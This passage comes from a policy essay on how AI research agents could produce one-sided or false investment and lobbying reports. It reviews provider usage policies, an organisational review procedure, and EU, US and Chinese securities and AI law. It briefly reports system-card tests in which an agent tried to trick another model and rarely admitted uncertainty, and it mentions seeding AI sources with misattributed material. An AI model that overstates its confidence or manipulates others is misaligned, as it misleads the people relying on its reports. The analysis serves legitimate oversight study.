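OpenAI also tested the agent for invented facts, using questions about people, and for social stereotypes. On ambiguous questions in the stereotype test, where the right answer was "unknown", the agent scored only 63%, because it was much less likely than some earlier models to say that it didn't know. OpenAI treated this as bias, but the same tendency would make a company report overconfident.

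OpenAI rated the agent's persuasion risk as "medium". In the three persuasion tests, the agent had to argue against a stated opinion, talk another model into donating money in a game, and trick another model into saying a secret word. None of the published tests examined whether a long report represented the available evidence fairly, or whether the agent would write a one-sided report on request.

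OpenAI did not rate the risk higher because the agent, though good at structured arguments, was slow, expensive and subject to low usage limits, which made it "ill-suited to scaled persuasion campaigns". This reasoning was reasonable in February 2025 but is less so now that a model can write a finance paper in under two minutes. It never applied to a promoter who needs one good report for three trustees. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks before release, which left persuasion largely to its usage policies and investigations of suspicious accounts.

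Newer models have replaced the one in the system card, so its figures are weak evidence about current products. Safety tests of a chat model also do not show that an agent built on it is safe. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) finds that safeguards designed for chat models are insufficient for deep research.

### What the providers now allow

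Two of the three large providers changed their rules in November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. For the third provider, Google, the entries below on expertise and politics follow the December 2024 version of its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*.

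| Provider | Financial advice | Political influence | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved | No political campaigning or lobbying | Needed for automated high-stakes actions, including financial ones |
| Anthropic | A personal recommendation on specific investments needs a qualified reviewer and a notice that AI helped produce it | No hidden sponsorship, fake outlets or false claims about policies | The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation |
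| Google | No misleading claims of financial expertise made to deceive | No misleading claims about government or democratic processes made to deceive | Needed for automated decisions that materially harm people's rights, including in finance |

Anthropic's rules on financial advice mainly protect individuals. If an adviser uses Claude to tell a retired teacher to put €2,000 into Norvik Pumps, a qualified person has to review the recommendation first. This requirement doesn't apply if a promoter publishes a report on Norvik for everyone, because the advice isn't personal. It also doesn't clearly apply to a memo for trustees with €20 million to invest, because Anthropic exempts internal research and analysis that isn't the actual recommendation given to an individual.

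The promoter is more likely to break the rules on deception. Anthropic forbids users from spreading content through outlets that only seem independent, and from seeding AI systems' sources with material that misrepresents who wrote it. These bans closely match the dangers of false agreement and planted sources. They would cover five blogs that praise Norvik under different names, even if every sentence were true. All three companies also prohibit fraud, which covers a knowingly false report.

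OpenAI's ban on lobbying is broader and harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use OpenAI's products for internal memos and research summaries, but not for fake comments or messages aimed at particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews each message. The page has no similar definition of lobbying. Read literally, the ban would stop Norvik from using ChatGPT to write a brief to members of parliament about the pump standard, however fair the brief was. It would also stop the farmers' association from using ChatGPT to write its reply.

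Enforcement depends on what the provider can see. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for signs of misuse. Anthropic can warn users, slow their access or close their accounts, and it prohibits using several accounts to avoid detection. But "What are Norvik's strengths?" looks the same from a promoter as from a pension fund. A provider might notice a hundred runs of that question, but it can't tell from the account who holds the shares or where the report will go.

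Checking users' identities could help a regulator find the author of a fraudulent report later, but it would not show whether a report is fair. Anthropic names two programmes in which users can apply for adjusted safeguards, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Neither is for financial research.

### A rule for an organisation

An employer knows much more than a provider. It knows why an analyst asked a question, what the firm holds, and who will act on the answer. A pension fund, ministry or newspaper could adopt this procedure:

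1. Before the research starts, write down which decision the report will inform, who could lose from a mistake, and roughly how much.
2. Give the agent tools for searching and reading only. It should have no access to trading accounts, email or the publishing system.
3. Have everyone who knows about the report declare any holdings in the company, and stop them from trading its shares until the organisation has published the report or dropped it.
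4. Check the report at the level that the stakes justify.
5. Have a named person approve it, reject it or send it back. That person should understand the subject, should not have requested the report, and should earn nothing extra if the answer is yes.
6. Let a different person carry out the trade or publication, and disclose the organisation's own position to outside readers.

The second step works better as a technical barrier than as an instruction. In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues distinguish controls that log an action from controls that block it. A log is enough for a memo that is only filed, but a trade based on a false report may be impossible to reverse by the time anyone reads the log.

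Firms have long separated research from the rest of their business to prevent conflicts of interest, but some still fail to do it properly. In May 2026 a Chinese regulator warned the broker Everbright Securities for failing to prevent conflicts between its research and its other business, 经济参考报 reported. Lawyers also recommend something close to the fifth step. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, which responded to an earlier version of OpenAI's policy, advised companies to require that a licensed professional oversee all professional recommendations.

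*Illustration, with assumed numbers.* The fourth step needs a way to decide how much checking is enough. Let $p$ be the chance that a report has a flaw that would change the decision, $d$ the chance that a check finds it, $L$ the loss from acting on the flawed report, and $C$ the cost of the check. The check is worth its cost if

$$p \times d \times L > C$$

Suppose that one report in ten has such a flaw. Comparing every claim with its source takes two and a half hours, costs €250 and finds half of these flaws. It pays for itself if the possible loss is more than

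$$\frac{250}{0.1 \times 0.5} = €5{,}000$$

A full check adds the opposite question, repeated runs and an outside expert. It costs €20,000 in total and finds 80% of the flaws. The extra €19,750 raises the chance of finding a flaw by 30 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the possible loss exceeds

$$\frac{19{,}750}{0.1 \times 0.3} \approx €658{,}000$$

A fund could therefore skip formal checks for a report that only helps to decide which companies to read about next, check the claims before a modest purchase, and pay for the full check before buying a large stake in Norvik. Both thresholds depend a good deal on the assumptions, and are five times as high if one report in fifty has a serious flaw.

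Approval easily becomes a formality. If an agent produces in a morning what takes a week to check, and the same person has to sign every report, that person will soon be signing reports without checking them properly. The organisation then has to limit how many reports may be used for decisions, or hire more reviewers. Even a well-run procedure protects only the organisation that adopts it. It does not restrain Norvik's promoter, who works alone and will not adopt a rule against misleading people.

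### European law on investment recommendations

Law is the only one of the four restrictions that can apply directly to the promoter. The main EU law is the Market Abuse Regulation, which covers shares and other instruments traded on EU markets. Article 20 requires anyone who produces or spreads investment recommendations to take reasonable care that the information is "objectively presented", and to disclose their interests and conflicts of interest. National regulators enforce the regulation.

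Under the detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2016/958, a recommendation must identify its author, separate facts from estimates and opinions, indicate its important sources, and label forecasts as forecasts. Analysts and firms that produce recommendations professionally must also state whether they hold a net position of more than 0.5% of the company's shares. The promoter with 50,000 of Norvik's 20 million shares holds only 0.25%, but like every author must still disclose interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

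These duties apply to any text that counts as a recommendation, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The definition covers information intended for the public or for distribution channels, so a private memo to three trustees probably falls outside it. A report on a company whose shares don't trade on a market probably does too. The definition is narrower for amateurs, covering them only if they directly propose an investment decision. The paragraph on Norvik praises the company but never tells anyone to buy, so it probably wouldn't count as a recommendation if an amateur published it.

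Article 12 of the same regulation fills part of this gap. It prohibits anyone from spreading information that gives false or misleading signals about a share if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was misleading. One of its examples, which fits the promoter almost exactly, is someone who buys shares, voices an opinion about them in the media, and profits from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict of interest.

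### American law on analysts and fraud

In the United States, Regulation Analyst Certification requires a broker's research report to include statements by the analyst that the views in it accurately reflect their personal views and whether any of their pay was tied to those views. This addresses analysts who recommend companies they privately despise. An analyst who believes an agent's report can still sign truthfully when its evidence is weak, because the certification covers the analyst's sincerity, not the quality of the evidence.

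The broadest anti-fraud provision is Rule 10b-5. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces it, and injured investors can also sue under it. It prohibits untrue statements of material fact, and omissions that make the author's other statements misleading, in connection with buying or selling securities. It applies to everyone, including people who sell stakes in unlisted companies, but a violation requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness. A junior analyst who carelessly pastes an agent's error into a memo has probably not broken it.

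In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, while a half-truth can. In the Norvik report, the sentence "Two of the three largest customers renewed their contracts" invites the reader to wonder about the third, so leaving out the tender looks like a half-truth. If the promoter deleted that one sentence and kept the ones about service income and the new factory, the case against the promoter would be much weaker, even though readers would have been told less.

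American brokers face a stricter standard. Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises them, requires their communications to be fair and balanced and to give readers a sound basis for judging the facts. This is the closest American securities rules come to banning selective evidence, but it binds only FINRA's member firms, not independent bloggers who use agents.

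Regulators have so far mostly applied these older rules to AI instead of writing new ones. Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026) notes that the SEC has adopted no AI-specific disclosure rules for companies that issue securities. The SEC judges their statements about AI by the usual standards for misleading investors, with particular attention to exaggerated claims about what their AI can do. FINRA's 2026 annual oversight report, which tells brokers what its examiners are looking at but creates no new legal duties, has a new section on generative AI. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Publishes 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) also lists fraud in small companies' shares, whose prices are the easiest to move, among the report's main concerns.

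### The EU's label for AI-written text

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires organisations and professionals who use AI to generate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this rule. The delays that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 concerned other parts of the Act, including the requirement that providers mark AI output so that software can recognise it.

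An exception greatly weakens the labelling duty. Text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A consultancy that reads its agent's report on pump efficiency and publishes it under its own name can therefore leave the label off. The exception is defensible, since a publisher who takes responsibility for the text helps readers more than a label does, but the Act doesn't require the reviewer to look for missing evidence.

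The duty also misses many of the documents that matter most in policy, such as a lobbying brief sent privately to a member of parliament, because they aren't published to inform the public. Where the label does appear, it probably won't make readers harder to persuade. Lobbying law doesn't fill the gap. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act, for instance, makes lobbyists report their clients and income but sets no standard for the evidence they present.

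### Proposals in China

Some Chinese proposals go further than a label. After the broker Founder Securities published a two-year-old policy announcement as if it were new, Tian Lihui, dean of the finance school at Nankai University, suggested three requirements for brokers that use AI in research. 经济参考报 (Economic Information Daily) sets them out:

- Every policy and every piece of data in a report must have a link to its original source that readers can verify.
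- AI may not directly supply the most important details, such as the date of a policy or a core figure, and a person must check them.
- The firm must keep a record of the whole process, including what AI changed and which employee was operating it.

These are one academic's proposals and have no legal force. The second would probably have stopped the error at Founder, because a reviewer would have had to confirm the date of the meeting. It also makes better use of limited human attention by directing it to a few facts instead of a whole report.

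The proposals would be less effective against selective evidence, because the true claims about Norvik would meet the first two requirements. The third requirement would help only if "the whole process" included search results that the agent never opened.

Another Chinese measure, already in force, addresses overconfidence. In February 2026 the Shanghai stock exchange revised its guidelines on the reports in which brokers value companies before their initial public offerings. The exchange now has standards for checking whether the profit forecasts in those reports came true and how the shares performed over the medium and long term. This is close to having an outsider keep a calibration record, though a short record proves little. The Shenzhen exchange tightened its requirements for internal quality and compliance reviews at the same time. Neither change was specifically about AI.

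### Downloadable models and unnamed authors

A promoter who loses an account can switch to a downloadable model and may lose very little quality. In the May 2026 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, the downloadable DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 28.7%, less than five points behind the leader, GPT-5.5. A large model needs expensive hardware, but many companies rent out such hardware. Provider policies therefore work best against people who are careless, lazy or unwilling to leave a familiar product. That may still be most people, which is a reason to keep the policies.

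Anonymity is harder for the law to deal with. An EU rule requires an author's name, but a promoter can invent one and host the website in a country that ignores requests from European regulators. But promoters profit by trading, and brokers must know who their customers are. Buying 50,000 shares shortly before a report appears and selling them shortly afterwards leaves a record that is usually easier to trace than the text. Tracing is harder when somebody else places the trade. It hardly works in public policy, because a company that gains from a new pump standard doesn't need to trade anything.

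### True statements that break no rule

Suppose the promoter removes the false and unsupported claims from the Norvik report and labels the forecast as an opinion, but still leaves out the fall in orders and the tender. The next table gives a plausible reading of how each rule would treat this report. A court might disagree, especially about the first two rules.

| Rule | Omits the tender | Also hides the author's shares |
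|---|---|---|
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Possibly a breach, if the report counts as a recommendation and isn't objectively presented | Probably a breach |
| US Rule 10b-5 | A breach only if the omission makes another statement misleading | Possibly a breach, if the author secretly plans to sell |
| US analyst certification | No breach if the analyst is sincere | No breach, unless the analyst also hides pay tied to the views |
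| EU AI Act | No breach | No breach |
| Providers' bans on deception | Unclear | More likely a breach, especially if someone is paying for the report in secret |

Regulators can check what is in the second column much more easily than what is in the first. They can establish an undisclosed holding from trading records. Deciding whether a report is balanced means judging all the evidence on a company, which few officials would want to do for every blog post.

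A legal duty to include all the important evidence could do more harm than selective reporting does. Norvik's lawyers could go through any critical article, find a favourable fact that it left out and threaten to sue. This would be easy for a company with a legal department, and a journalist with one week for the story might drop it in response.

### What restrictions cost honest users

Restrictions would probably hurt legitimate short sellers first. They deliberately publish one-sided reports, profit if readers agree, and are sometimes the first to expose a fraud. Requiring them to disclose their positions seems fair, but requiring a balanced account of a company they believe is fraudulent does not. A ban on pseudonyms also seems unfair, because although a pseudonym can hide an author's bad record, it can also protect the author from retaliation. Article 21 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation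 requires authorities to take press freedom and journalistic standards into account, unless the writer profits from the information or means to mislead the market.

Automated detection of misuse would mostly catch innocent people. *Illustration, with assumed numbers.* Suppose that a million people use agents to research companies and that one in a thousand intends to mislead investors. A detector recognises 80% of the misusers and wrongly flags 2% of everybody else. It then flags 800 misusers and

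$$999{,}000 \times 0.02 = 19{,}980$$

honest users, so about 96% of the flagged accounts belong to people who have done nothing wrong. A provider could reasonably use such a detector to choose accounts for human review. Closing accounts automatically would be indefensible.

A licence requirement would be worse still for small investors. Banks have licences, lawyers and their own data, so they would keep their agents. Someone with €5,000 in Norvik shares would lose the cheapest way to find out about the tender. Peng and colleagues worry that stronger financial agents could concentrate capital among those with privileged access to them. OpenAI's policy allows case-by-case exceptions for approved partners, who are more likely to be large institutions than private shareholders.

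Restrictions on how people use agents and their reports burden honest users less than restrictions on who may use them. An honest author can comply with a rule to disclose holdings in one sentence, and is unaffected by a ban on publishing under five false identities. Both rules leave the pension fund's analyst, the journalist and the small investor free to use the same agent as the promoter. However, readers still have to find out what a true report has omitted.
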